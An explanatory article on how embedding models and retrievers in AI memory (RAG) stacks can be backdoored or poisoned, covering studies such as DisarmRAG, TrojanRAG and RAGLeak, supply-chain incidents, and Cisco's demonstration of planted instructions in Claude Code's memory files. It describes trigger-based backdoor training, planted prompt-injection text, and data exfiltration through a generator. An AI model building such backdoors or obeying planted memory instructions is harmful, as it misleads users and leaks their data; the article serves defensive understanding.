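# Corrupted embedding models and retrieval components in AI memory: how the compromise works and why security tools miss it

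## What is an AI memory stack, and who supplies its parts?

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can draw on what it learned in training and on the prompt, which is the text that the surrounding software gives it. Neither usually includes a firm's contracts or a conversation from months ago. Developers therefore give the model a memory, which consists of texts stored outside the model and software that finds the few relevant ones and copies them into the prompt. Researchers proposed the usual arrangement, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in 2020, and it has become a common way to build assistants that must draw on a particular set of documents. The parts that write, store, search and return these texts form the memory stack.

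The stack searches the collection and gives the language model only a handful of passages, so a fault in the search can affect the answer even when the language model and the stored documents are both sound. Most organisations assemble this search software from parts that other people made rather than writing it from scratch.

### From a document to an answer

Suppose a firm loads its forty-page staff handbook into an assistant. The handbook covers too many subjects to serve as one unit, so a program first cuts it into chunks of a few paragraphs each. Small chunks isolate a fact but can leave out the sentence that explains it, while large ones include irrelevant text and take up room in the prompt. For *BGE-M3 Georgian*, a search model for Georgian literature, EchoesML cut the works of nine authors into 2,390 chunks of 500 to 1,200 characters, each ending at a sentence boundary. Many other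 developers let neighbouring chunks overlap, so that a sentence near a boundary appears in both.

Next, an embedding model, which is a neural network, turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. It places texts with similar meanings close together. One popular example is bge-m3, from the Chinese non-profit laboratory BAAI. MTEB, a public leaderboard of embedding models, lists it at 568 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), which is small compared with the language models it serves. It accepts up to 8,192 tokens, or word pieces, and its embeddings are 1,024 numbers long. A person would learn nothing from looking at those numbers, because they carry information only through their position relative to other embeddings from the same model.

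A vector store then keeps each embedding together with a link to the original chunk and, usually, labels such as the date and file name. All of these steps happen before anyone submits a query.

An employee now types, "How long do I have to claim back a hotel bill?" The same embedding model converts the question into an embedding. The handbook's wording may be different ("reimbursement requests for accommodation must reach the finance office within 30 days"), so a search for shared words could miss it, but the two embeddings should lie near each other. The retriever, the component that scores stored texts against a query, returns the best matches. *DisarmRAG* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on retrievers, describes this step formally. Given a knowledge base D = {T₁, …, Tₙ} and a query Q, the retriever encodes Q and every Tᵢ into one shared space and selects the k texts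 with the highest similarity, called the top-k. Comparing the query with every entry in a store of millions would take too long, so most vector databases use an index that checks only the regions likely to hold a match and occasionally misses the nearest text.

Many systems add a reranker. An embedding model processes the question and the chunk separately, and in the handbook's case it processed the chunk weeks earlier. A reranker processes both together and scores the pair. This is usually more accurate but slower, so developers run it only on a shortlist, perhaps narrowing fifty chunks to five. NVIDIA's *baai / bge-m3*, a reference page for the model, repeats its creators' advice to add a reranker to hybrid retrieval, which combines search methods and can include exact word matching.

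Finally, the software pastes the remaining chunks and the question into a template and sends the result to the language model, which answers that the employee has 30 days.

### How the search measures similarity

The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For a query q and a document d,

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The numerator is the dot product, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists. The denominator is the product of the two embeddings' lengths. A score of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. Some models, such as chip maker FuriosaAI's build of BAAI's *bge-m3*, return embeddings already scaled to length 1, so the dot product alone is the cosine.

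A two-dimensional example is enough to show the arithmetic. The hotel question is the vector q = (1, 0). Document A, the reimbursement rule, is (0.9, 0.436), and document B, a page about booking meeting rooms, is (0.6, 0.8). All three vectors have length 1, to within rounding.

- Score of A: 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.436 = 0.90, an angle of about 26 degrees.
- Score of B: 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.60, an angle of about 53 degrees.

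The retriever returns A when k = 1, and A followed by B when k = 2. The vector store has no other information about which document answers the question, so if an altered embedding model had placed B nearer to (1, 0) than A, the same correct arithmetic would have ranked B first.

An embedding model acquires these positions through contrastive training. Each training example contains a query, a passage that answers it, and several passages that do not. The model embeds them all, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters so that the query and its match move together while the query and the other passages move apart. In the common form of the method, the quantity to be made small is

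loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(sᵢ⁻/τ) ) ]

where s⁺ is the similarity of the matching pair, the sᵢ⁻ are the similarities of the wrong pairs, and τ, the temperature, sets how much small differences count. EchoesML used a temperature of 0.02. At that setting A's lead of 0.30 over B becomes a ratio of e¹⁵, about 3.3 million to one; the loss is practically zero and training leaves the pair where it is. If B had scored 0.89, the ratio would be only 1.65 to one, and the procedure would push B away.

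The model learns most from near misses, so developers look for them. EchoesML trained bge-m3 further on 14,340 examples, each with one correct passage and seven "hard negatives", wrong passages that the original bge-m3 had ranked in its top eight. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote the queries. This kind of training moves whichever passage the data marks as the match closer to the query, without checking that the match is correct.

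EchoesML also measured how often the right passage appeared among the top eight results. It appeared for 52% of the Georgian queries with the original bge-m3 and for 73% with the adapted version, so a healthy model tuned for this material still failed on more than a quarter of the test. Even the 73% is somewhat uncertain, because EchoesML describes the test passages as unseen in training but reports the same count, 2,390, for the chunks in the training corpus and the passages in the test. The matching counts alone don't show whether the two sets overlap.

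### Memories that an agent writes itself

People wrote the handbook, and it changes rarely. An agent, a language model that works through a task in steps and can use other software, may also write its own entries. Suppose a user tells a travel-booking agent in May that they have moved to Lyon and can no longer manage night trains. When the conversation ends, the software prompts a language model to pick out what is worth keeping. The model writes two short notes, "lives in Lyon" and "avoids night trains", and the stack embeds and stores them with the date and the user's identity. In September the user asks for a trip to Vienna. The stack embeds the request, finds the note about night trains among the top-k and adds it to the prompt, and the agent proposes a daytime connection.

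Some memory systems also search before they write. The embedding model should place a new note, "lives in Lyon", close to an older one, "lives in Nantes". If the search then finds the old note, a language model can decide to replace it. If the search misses it, both notes stay in the store and contradict each other. The embedding model thus affects what an agent keeps as well as what it later recalls. Errors can also accumulate, because an agent that acts on a wrong memory may record the outcome as a new one. Quite possibly nobody reads the agent's notes, whereas someone at the firm presumably proofread the handbook.

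### Where the parts come from

A memory stack has a fairly long software supply chain, which consists of all the parts made by others and the tools and channels through which those parts arrive.

| Part | What it does | Usual suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration library | Splits documents, calls the other parts, fills the prompt template | Open-source projects such as LangChain and LlamaIndex |
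| Embedding model | Turns text into embeddings | Model hubs, in original or modified versions; hosted services |
| Vector store | Keeps embeddings and finds the nearest ones | Open-source databases such as Chroma, Milvus and Qdrant; managed services such as Pinecone; add-ons to ordinary databases, such as pgvector |
| Reranker | Reorders the shortlist | The same hubs and hosted services |
| Memory library | Decides what an agent stores, updates and deletes | Projects and companies such as Mem0 and Letta |

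The largest model hub is Hugging Face, a website where anyone with an account can publish a model. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than two million public models there. About half had fewer than 200 downloads in total, and the 200 most popular accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. Independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025. Many of these developers adapt, compress and redistribute other people's models.

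Dai and colleagues count over 355 fine-tuned and 67 quantised versions of the embedding model bge-m3, and at least 161 third-party variants of another family, multilingual-e5-large. Fine-tuning means training a model further on narrower material, as EchoesML did. Quantising means storing its parameters with fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. For the bge-m3 counts, they cite the 2024 paper that introduced the model, which is unlikely to list versions other people made afterwards. The numbers more probably come from the model's Hugging Face page, where such lists grow over time, so they are best treated as an undated snapshot.

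In a sample that Dai and colleagues list, a Korean version had 85,492 downloads and two Spanish legal versions had about 75,000 each, while others had fewer than a thousand. One of the Spanish versions is named "bge-m3-es-legal-tmp-6", which looks like a temporary file's name. Other repackaged versions fall outside these categories. FuriosaAI's build is made to run on the company's own chips, and *bge-m3-burnpack*, from an individual user, Lucie666, converts the model to another file format, for which Hugging Face does not track downloads.

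Developers who don't want to run an embedding model themselves can use a hosted service. They send text over the internet and receive embeddings back, and normally never hold the model's parameters. The host also decides how long the service lasts. NVIDIA, for example, has deprecated its *bge-m3* endpoint and asks users to move to another model. Embeddings from different models do not share a space, so customers who change models must embed their entire collection again. Customers who want to keep their old embeddings must find the same model elsewhere, for instance in Fireworks AI's *BGE-M3* (2026), a hosted version that appeared in June 2026.

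The share of Hugging Face downloads that are embedding models is harder to establish than published figures suggest. Dai and colleagues report that text encoders, networks that turn text into numerical representations, account for over 45% of all model downloads. Their source, *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (Bourdois, 2025), covers only the fifty organisations and individuals with the most downloads as of 1 October 2025. Those fifty made up 80% of the site's downloads, so their text encoders account for about 36% of the total, and encoders from other publishers would add to that. The category also includes models that aren't specific to AI memory. Roughly half of it (22.3 percentage points) consists of general-purpose base models such as Google's BERT, which developers mostly use as a starting point for other models. The remaining 22.7 points include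 embedding models, the largest group, but also classifiers, such as those that label a review as positive or negative.

A 2026 count separates the categories better. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* covers the 3,000 most-downloaded models on 9 July 2026 and breaks down their 2.81 billion downloads over the previous 30 days by task. Sentence similarity accounted for 17.5%, feature extraction for 6.8% and text ranking, the category for rerankers, for 4.1%. Together, these three tasks made up 28.4% of downloads, compared with 17.6% for models that generate text. One small embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 255.4 million downloads in the month, 9.1% of the sample. The two samples are too different to treat the gap between 22.7% and 28.4% as growth.

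Neither count shows how many systems are in use. As Friedman explains, Hugging Face records a download whenever a computer requests certain files, so an automated test that fetches the same model every night adds thirty downloads a month, while a company that fetched it once and has used it to answer millions of questions adds one. Dai and colleagues also quote an estimate that about 15% of enterprise AI projects rely on open repositories on Hugging Face, but their source is an article from a single company, Trax Technologies, so the estimate deserves less weight than the counts.

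Dai and colleagues conclude from these habits that an attacker could publish a corrupted retriever, advertise it as an adaptation for some language or profession, and wait for developers to adopt it. The download figures support part of this argument, since developers do fetch specialised variants from people they have never met. But the figures don't measure how many developers check a variant before using it.

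Such a variant might contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, such as a word, a phrase or a type of query. In the firm's assistant, a backdoored embedding model could handle every question about the handbook correctly except those that mention one supplier, whose name would be the trigger. Staff who ask only about hotel bills would never see the faulty behaviour.

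## How does corrupting retrieval differ from a supply-chain attack that runs code or steals data?

A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through something they chose to install. The backdoored embedding model in the firm's assistant qualifies because the firm downloaded it from a hub. But in most supply-chain attacks that security teams have dealt with, hostile code ran on the victim's computer and let the attackers in or stole passwords and files. A corrupted embedding model needs no hostile code, because it turns text into numbers as a normal model does, but some of those numbers are wrong.

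### Three attacks that ran hostile code

The best-known example is the attack on SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software monitors computer networks. Intruders got into the company's build system and added hidden code to Orion updates, which SolarWinds signed as genuine and distributed from March 2020. Up to 18,000 customers installed them. The code stayed inactive for up to two weeks before contacting the intruders' servers. The intruders then broke further into a small share of the networks, including those of nine US federal agencies and about a hundred companies. The security firm FireEye uncovered the operation that December while investigating a theft from its own network, and the US government later attributed it to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

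Attackers can also run code through model files. Many developers save a model's parameters with pickle, a Python file format that can also hold instructions that Python runs while loading the file. On 20 January 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face whose files opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an outsider run commands on the computer that loaded them. Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged either model, so ReversingLabs named the technique nullifAI. Hugging Face removed both models within 24 hours and improved the scanner. The harm was probably slight. ReversingLabs thought the models looked like a proof of concept, and CNCF's *nullifAI*, an entry in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's records of such compromises, lists no victims.

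In September 2026 attackers hijacked packages of MemOS, MemTensor's open-source framework for storing and recalling agents' memories. Developers install these packages from npm and PyPI, the public registries for JavaScript and Python software. *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the hijacked npm versions launched a hidden program when the agent's gateway started and again whenever the agent recalled a memory. The program received the user's prompt, searched the machine for passwords and access keys, and sent what it found to an outside server. It could also copy itself into other packages, although 林 (2026) wrote three days later, in the Taiwanese news report *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵*, that nobody had yet seen it spread.

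These attackers had code running when agents looked things up in memory. They used it to steal credentials, and The Hacker News does not report any altered memories.

### Five points of comparison

| | Attack that runs code or steals data | Corrupted embedding model |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker alters | Program code, or a file that makes a program run code | The model's parameters, and through them the positions of texts |
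| When the harm occurs | Usually at installation, loading or start-up, or soon after | When a query activates the backdoor, perhaps months later |
| Who performs the harmful act | The attacker's code, or the attacker working through it | The victim's own language model, or a person who trusts its answer |
| What trace remains | Unfamiliar files, processes and network connections; a known bad version | Search results that look ordinary, and the parameters themselves |
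| What recovery requires | Removing the code, changing exposed passwords and keys, installing a clean version | Replacing the model, embedding the collection again, reviewing answers and memories that came from bad results |

An incident at LiteLLM, a library for calling many different language models, shows how much the left-hand column helps an investigator. Two hijacked versions were live on PyPI for about 40 minutes on 24 March 2026. They collected passwords and keys, encrypted them and sent them to a domain that resembled the project's own. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) listed the two version numbers, the name of a file to look for, two suspicious domains and the few hours in which an installation might have picked up the bad code. Users could use these to find out fairly quickly whether the attack had reached them.

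The maintainers could also vouch for their older releases, from version 1.78.0 to 1.82.6, by comparing the contents of each with its source code. An embedding model has no readable source to compare it with. Fine-tuning is meant to change a model's parameters, so a difference between a specialised version of bge-m3 and the original doesn't show that anyone tampered with it. Using a file format that cannot hold code would have blocked the nullifAI models, but it wouldn't keep out corrupted parameters.

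Timing separates the two attacks less clearly than the table suggests, because the code in Orion also waited before it acted. But that code eventually had to contact its operators for them to gain anything from it. The firm's backdoored embedding model doesn't need to contact anyone, so the attacker can publish it, do nothing more, and never learn which firms adopted it.

When an employee at one of those firms asks about the supplier whose name is the trigger, the embedding model places the question near the wrong contract. The vector store computes the similarities correctly and returns that contract. The language model summarises it accurately, and the employee pays an invoice that the correct contract would have ruled out. The harmful act is a payment by an authorised member of staff. If the firm keeps records of its searches, they contain a query and a list of genuine company documents,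 so only someone who knows which contract should have come first would notice a problem.

### Why a clean model is only the start of recovery

LiteLLM told affected users to change every password and key on the machine, delete the hostile file if they found it, and pin the library to a safe version. After a serious intrusion, investigators must also check what else the attackers reached. But the library's data generally remains usable after a version change, whereas embeddings already in a vector store can't be used with a new embedding model.

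The reason lies in how these models learn. The training loss described earlier depends only on the similarities between texts. Suppose R is a rotation that turns every embedding by the same angle. Rotations preserve dot products, so for any query q and document d,

(Rq) · (Rd) = q · d

Rotating a model's embeddings doesn't change its similarities, loss or search results. Training doesn't favour any orientation, so two models trained separately need not end up with the same one.

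The two-dimensional example shows what happens when a developer mixes them. The hotel question was (1, 0), the reimbursement rule A was (0.9, 0.436) and the meeting-room page B was (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the replacement model rotates the old model's vectors by 90 degrees, so that it embeds the question as (0, 1).

- If the developer embeds the documents again, A becomes (−0.436, 0.9) and B becomes (−0.8, 0.6). The scores are 0.90 for A and 0.60 for B, as before.
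- If the developer keeps the old document embeddings, the scores are 0.436 for A and 0.80 for B, so the meeting-room page comes first.

Neither model in this example is faulty. Real models differ by more than a rotation. They also differ in which texts they represent as similar, and their embeddings may differ in length. The vector store will normally reject a query embedding of the wrong length, which reveals the mismatch. But if both models produce 1,024 numbers, the search runs without an error and returns a list that is close to meaningless.

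If a firm replaces a corrupted variant of bge-m3 with the original, the old index may still seem to work, because the variant was fine-tuned from the original's parameters and the two embedding spaces may roughly agree. But any document that the corrupted model misplaced would keep its wrong position until the firm embedded it again. Using a learned formula to translate the old embeddings into the new space saves time in an ordinary upgrade, but it has the same weakness here because it starts from embeddings that the firm no longer trusts.

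Recomputing the embeddings is often cheap. For a collection of ten million chunks of 250 tokens each, or 2.5 billion tokens, it would cost $50 at an assumed price of two US cents per million tokens, and $5,000 at a hundred times that price. The new embeddings would fill about 41 gigabytes at four bytes per number, and a firm that wants no interruption must temporarily keep both the old and new indexes. The labour probably costs more. Engineers have to rebuild the index, reset any minimum similarity score tuned to the old model, and test the results. They also need the original texts. If the stack kept only embeddings and links, and someone has since deleted or edited the linked files, the firm cannot reproduce the old collection.

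Even a perfect new index doesn't undo what people and agents did with the old results. For example, a corrupted embedding model might have kept returning another traveller's preferences to the travel agent that remembers a user's move to Lyon, leading it to book a sleeper train and record "accepts night trains" as a new memory. Embedding the collection again with a clean model gives that false memory an accurate position, so the agent will find it more reliably. If the stack looked for an older note to update and found the wrong one, the language model may also have replaced a correct memory, which can't be recovered unless the system keeps backups or past versions.

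To clean up properly, the firm would need provenance records showing which texts the retriever returned for each answer and which memories the agent wrote afterwards. Without them, someone has to review everything the agent wrote while the corrupted model was in service, and the firm may not know when that period began.

### Attacks that combine the two

Cisco demonstrated an attack that uses hostile code to corrupt an AI assistant's memory. The target was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, which keeps notes about a user's projects in plain text files. In the version Cisco tested, the assistant copied the first 200 lines of these files into its system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives before the user's request. In the demonstration, a user asks the assistant to set up a downloaded project and agrees when it proposes installing the npm packages the project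 needs. One package contains a script that runs during installation and overwrites the memory files of every project on the machine. The script also changes the user's settings so that the altered instructions survive a restart.

The researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin every reply with a fixed phrase, and the assistant followed it at each prompt. They then planted false security practices and asked the assistant where to store an API key, a password that one program uses to identify itself to another. The assistant recommended writing the key directly into a source file that the whole team would share. It advised against the usual safer methods and gave no warning.

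Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. The fix was in place by 14 April 2026, when Help Net Security interviewed Cisco's Idan Habler about the finding for *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026). Anthropic also told Cisco that it treats the user of a machine as fully trusted, so scripts running under the user's account are allowed to change settings and memories, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. This position is largely reasonable, because a script with those permissions could have stolen the user's keys instead. But deleting a malicious package doesn't undo what it wrote. In the commentary *When the AI Forgets What It Knows* (2026), security practitioner Munera points out that memory files from before the update may still contain an attacker's instructions and advises developers to review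 them by hand.

*Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a post for the software-security foundation OWASP by one of the Cisco researchers, argues more broadly that organisations should protect agent memory as carefully as passwords, because an agent that stores hostile text can carry one bad input into many later decisions. The experiment supports this for one product but does not measure how many other assistants have the same weakness, a question the post leaves open.

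Unlike the firm's assistant, Claude Code loaded its memory file directly, without an embedding model or similarity search. Cisco's script changed the stored text, which makes the case similar to corpus poisoning. A person who opened the file could have read the false instructions, whereas in retriever poisoning every stored text can be correct.

*RAGLeak* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that steals data without running any code. The attacker publishes a backdoored language model for use as the generator in a RAG system, the part that writes the answer. The attacker has no access to the victim's retriever or documents, but can send questions to the finished system as any user might. The model answers ordinary questions normally. When a question contains the trigger, the retriever fetches relevant documents as usual and the generator reproduces them in a scrambled form,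 which the attacker unscrambles with a second language model.

They tested three small models on medical conversations, company emails and computer code, with an unmodified embedding model returning the top three documents. The attack succeeded in 58% to 100% of attempts, depending on the model and the material. The backdoor barely affected ordinary answers. On the medical and email questions, a standard measure of their similarity to reference answers changed by at most 0.02. Three methods for detecting leaks cut the success rate by at most 10 percentage points, compared with up to 100 points for an earlier attack that copied documents word for word.

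"Success" means that the recovered text scored above 0.5 on ROUGE-L, a 0-to-1 measure of overlapping word sequences, so it includes partial recoveries. This threshold works poorly for code. Models without a backdoor passed it in 40% to 44% of cases, presumably because a sound answer to a programming question often resembles the retrieved code. On the medical and email data, these models passed it in 1% of cases or fewer, so success there is much stronger evidence of a leak.

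RAGLeak shows that altered parameters can be used to steal data as well as to sabotage retrieval. The attacker receives the documents in the answer to a permitted question, so the victim sees no unfamiliar program or connection to an unknown server. Unlike the publisher of a corrupted embedding model, however, the attacker has to return and query the system.

### Has anyone found a corrupted embedding model in real use?

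The evidence for corrupted embedding models appears to come only from laboratories. Researchers such as Dai and colleagues built the altered retrievers they studied, and none of the real incidents described here involved one. RAGLeak, which concerns a different component, is also a laboratory result.

A sceptic would say that attackers have easier ways to make money than corrupting retrieval. After the March incident, attackers compromised LiteLLM again in October, according to *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026). In November, attackers compromised Microsoft's library for building agents, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026). In both cases, the hostile code ran when Python started and collected credentials. Attackers can also simply publish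 models that run hostile code. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned*, updated in July 2026, reports pickle-based model files on Hugging Face that downloaded programs for controlling the victim's computer remotely.

An attacker can use a stolen cloud key within minutes, and it works much the same whoever owned it. To profit from a corrupted retriever, an attacker must guess which questions matter to a firm they may know nothing about, wait for the firm to adopt the model, and hope that somebody acts on a wrong answer. An attacker who only wants to mislead an assistant could instead plant a document where the assistant will search. The MemOS hijacking is perhaps the best evidence for sceptics who doubt that attackers would bother to corrupt retrieval, since those attackers were already inside a memory system and still targeted the keys.

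The usual reply is that the lack of reported cases proves little if nobody would have noticed them. Let p be the probability, before looking at the record, that a corrupted embedding model is in use somewhere, and let d be the chance that someone would have found and reported it. After a period with no reports, Bayes' rule gives

probability of an undetected case = p(1 − d) / [ p(1 − d) + (1 − p) ]

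Suppose p is 10%. If d is 90%, the silence lowers the estimate to about 1%. If d is 5%, the estimate falls only to 9.5%. Both values of d are invented, but the comparison with MemOS suggests that the real one is low. According to the Taiwanese account, the first malicious MemOS version appeared at 02:23 UTC on 23 September. The security company Socket published *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026) at 09:16, less than seven hours later. Several companies commercially inspect new packages for hostile code. That kind of inspection would find very little in an embedding model that contains no code and opens no connection.

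This reply explains why the silence shouldn't lower the original estimate, p, but it gives no reason to raise it, and the sceptic's argument about motives is a reason to set p low. That argument is most convincing for thieves who want quick money. It is weaker for attackers who want lasting influence over what an organisation reads, such as a supplier who wants a rival's documents to stay out of sight, or an intelligence service that can wait, as the SolarWinds intruders did.

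Criminals have also begun to tamper with AI tools while they steal. *SANDWORM_MODE* (Raj, 2026) analyses a February 2026 campaign that used npm packages named to resemble popular ones, including Claude Code's. The malware stole credentials, copied itself, and poisoned the AI tools on its victims' machines. It did so by running code, which for now is easier than corrupting an embedding model. How long that stays true depends partly on how much skill and computing it takes to corrupt a model without spoiling its ordinary results.

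## How can an embedding model be made to return the wrong texts?

An attacker can corrupt an embedding model with the same contrastive training that developers use to improve one. If the training data labels a wrong passage as the match for certain queries, the model learns to return that passage for them. It is harder to do this without affecting the results for other queries, which matters because developers would soon drop a model that searched badly in general.

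### Two goals in one training run

Researchers who build such models usually combine two losses. Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Backdoor in the Loop*, write the quantity that training makes small as

loss = clean loss + λ × attack loss

The clean loss is an ordinary retrieval loss, like the one given earlier, calculated on normal queries. The attack loss often has the same form, but it uses only queries that contain the trigger and treats the attacker's chosen passage as the correct one. The number λ sets the weight of the attack loss, so setting it to zero gives normal fine-tuning. If λ is too high, the model may link the trigger firmly to the chosen passage but do worse on ordinary searches.

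Suppose the supplier's name is the trigger in the firm's assistant. An employee asks how long they have to claim back a hotel bill, without naming the supplier. The corrupted model embeds the question at (1, 0), as a sound model would, and the reimbursement rule A outscores the meeting-room page B by 0.90 to 0.60. A colleague then asks the same question about a hotel stay arranged by the supplier, and includes the supplier's name. A sound model would embed this question near the first, but the corrupted model embeds it at (0.5, 0.866), 60 degrees away.

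- Score of A: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.866 × 0.436 = 0.83.
- Score of B: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.866 × 0.8 = 0.99.

The retriever now ranks B first, although the documents haven't moved. At a temperature of 0.02, the value EchoesML used, moving the triggered question cuts the attack loss from 15 to about 0.0003. The clean loss doesn't change, because the question without the supplier's name is still at (1, 0). Training can meet both goals as long as the network can distinguish the two questions, and a name that appears in only one of them is enough to distinguish them.

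The attack needs a turn of less than 60 degrees. A lies at about 26 degrees and B at about 53, so B outranks A once the question has turned past the midpoint, at about 40 degrees. With k = 2, however, the retriever returns both documents whichever ranks first, and the language model may still use the right one. Xu and colleagues point out that raising every document's score by the same amount leaves the results unchanged, so only relative scores matter. To keep A from the language model, the attacker has to make at least k other documents rank above it, so success depends on what else is in the collection.

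### From grammar mistakes to insecure code

Long, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers in Grammars*, used grammar mistakes as the trigger. They trained DPR, an influential retriever design from 2020, on pairs of questions and passages, some of which had mistakes typical of language learners in both the question and the passage. The model learned to match questions containing mistakes with passages containing mistakes. The researchers then added 10,000 passages with mistakes to a Wikipedia collection of 21 million, making up 0.048% of the total.

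When a question had no mistakes, a planted passage reached the top five at most 1.5% of the time on any of the five sets of test questions, and the correct passage appeared about as often as with a clean model. When the question contained mistakes, a planted passage reached the top five between 9% and 52% of the time. In one of the paper's examples, an ungrammatical question about the height of a Harry Potter actor retrieves an advertisement for a skirt. The figure of 0.048% is a little misleading because it represents 10,000 passages, which is a lot to slip into most collections, and the attack counted as successful if any one of them appeared.

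Long and colleagues also found that the backdoor grew stronger when the model was trained with hard negatives, the near-miss passages that developers use to teach a model finer distinctions. On one question set, a model trained with a mixture of random and hard negatives returned a planted passage in the top five for 12.5% of the faulty questions, compared with 59.9% for a model trained with hard negatives alone. They attribute the difference to random negatives sometimes including other passages with mistakes. Training pushes those passages away from the query, which weakens the false association, whereas hard negatives come almost entirely from clean text. The stronger backdoor was also easier to notice, because 14.5% of correctly written questions now returned a planted passage.

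In this design, the attacker contaminates the training data and the victim trains the model. In Cheng and colleagues' *TrojanRAG* (2024), the attacker trains the retriever, plants matching texts, and publishes the result as a tool for updating a language model's knowledge. The attacker needs no access to the language model itself. Also in 2024, Cody Clop and Yannick Teglia linked all queries on a chosen subject to one fixed document. According to Xu and colleagues, that document contained a prompt injection, text written so that a language model will follow it as an instruction.

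Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, applied the idea to assistants that look up existing code before writing new code. They altered a retriever built on CodeBERT, a model trained on both code and English, so that it favoured code carrying a hidden mark when a programmer's request contained a particular common word. They then planted ten marked, insecure snippets in a collection of about 22,000. They tested three such words, each appearing in 6% to 8% of requests.

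In the main tests, an insecure snippet reached the top five results for 37% to 51% of the requests that contained the word. With an earlier method, BadCode, the figure was 0.2% to 2.3%. The new attack's highest result, 51.29%, came from an attacker who had not seen the collection, although the paper's introduction attributes it to one who had. On requests without the word, the corrupted retriever performed no worse than a clean one.

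In the same setting, 41% of the code that GPT-4o wrote was insecure, according to the language model that judged it. But 17.6% was insecure with no attack, so the backdoor contributed less than the paper's headline figure of over 40%. Its contribution looks smaller still when the attack is compared with BadCode. BadCode put a planted snippet in the top ten for no more than about 4% of requests, yet 18% to 23% of DeepSeek-R1's code in those tests was insecure, compared with 7.6% when there was no attack. Snippets that almost never reached the language model can't explain most of that rise. Measured against BadCode, the new attack added between 5 and 21 percentage points for GPT-4o, which is at most about half of the headline figure.

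### Attacks on chosen questions

Getting a false text into the top-k doesn't help the attacker if the language model rejects it. Dai and colleagues found that the success rate of earlier attacks fell from roughly 80% to roughly 25% when the system prompt asked the language model to check the retrieved text and use its own knowledge. Their attack, DisarmRAG, therefore plants both false passages about the question and a separate instruction to trust whatever the retriever returns. The instruction is unrelated to the question's subject, so a normal retriever would be unlikely to return it. The researchers edit the retriever's parameters to make it return the instruction for one chosen question.

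The edit mainly moves the planted instruction's embedding. During training, a penalty helps keep the chosen question and similar ones near their old positions, because other searches depend on those positions. Nobody else searches for the instruction, so the edit can move its embedding freely.

DisarmRAG made GPT-4o mini give the attacker's answer instead of the correct one for 94% of the chosen questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. The best attack that only planted texts succeeded on 48%. DisarmRAG succeeded 80% to 95% of the time with five other language models, and 65% to 84% of the time with two other retrievers, SimCSE and GTE. Most of these figures come from editing the retriever separately for each question. When the researchers edited one retriever for 25 questions at once, the attack succeeded on 78% of them, and the retriever's scores on ordinary searches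 fell slightly.

Dai and colleagues also retested *TrojanRAG*, whose best version reached 65%. A version trained to return both kinds of planted text always returned the false passages and never the instruction. The false passages already resemble the question, so the model easily learns to return them, but then makes little progress in learning to return the unrelated instruction. Dai and colleagues are a rival team, and TrojanRAG's own developers might have got better results from it.

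In *Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) edited a single retriever for 100 chosen questions at once. An edit for one question can undo an edit for another, so their method separates questions whose edits would conflict and then combines the edits. They tested bge-m3, the model with hundreds of third-party versions, and Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, planting five false passages for each question. On Natural Questions, the average number of false passages in the Qwen model's top five results rose from 2.65 to 4.93 after an edit that changed 1.58% of its parameters. For bge-m3, it rose from 3.18 to 4.90. On other questions, the average number of correct passages in the top five changed by at most 0.021.

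The unedited models already returned many of the false passages, so planting them did much of the damage. Liu and colleagues measured the two effects separately by giving the search results to small language models. These are the shares of Mistral-7B's responses that contained the attacker's answer:

| Question set | No planted texts | Planted texts, original retriever | Planted texts, edited retriever |
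|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 7% | 94% | 96% |
| Natural Questions | 3% | 73% | 98% |
| MS MARCO | 3% | 47% | 93% |

Editing the model nearly doubled the rate on MS MARCO but made almost no difference on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. An attacker who can tune the wording of the planted texts gains even less from editing. On Natural Questions, the best such attack got an average of 4.84 false passages into bge-m3's top five results without changing the model. Liu and colleagues reply that such wording looks unnatural and that filters can catch it.

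### Corrupting a search without adding documents

Xu and colleagues' attack requires no planted texts. The attacker publishes a corrupted retriever, and the victim uses it to search an unaltered collection. The victim's system is an agent that reads the question, writes a query, receives the top three passages, and decides whether to search again or answer. A bad passage can therefore distort the next query as well as the answer, but the agent also gets more chances to find the right evidence.

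In this system, every search combines the user's original question with the agent's latest query, so a trigger in the question remains in every search however the agent rewords its query. An agent that sent only its own query might drop the trigger after the first round, but the experiments don't cover that case.

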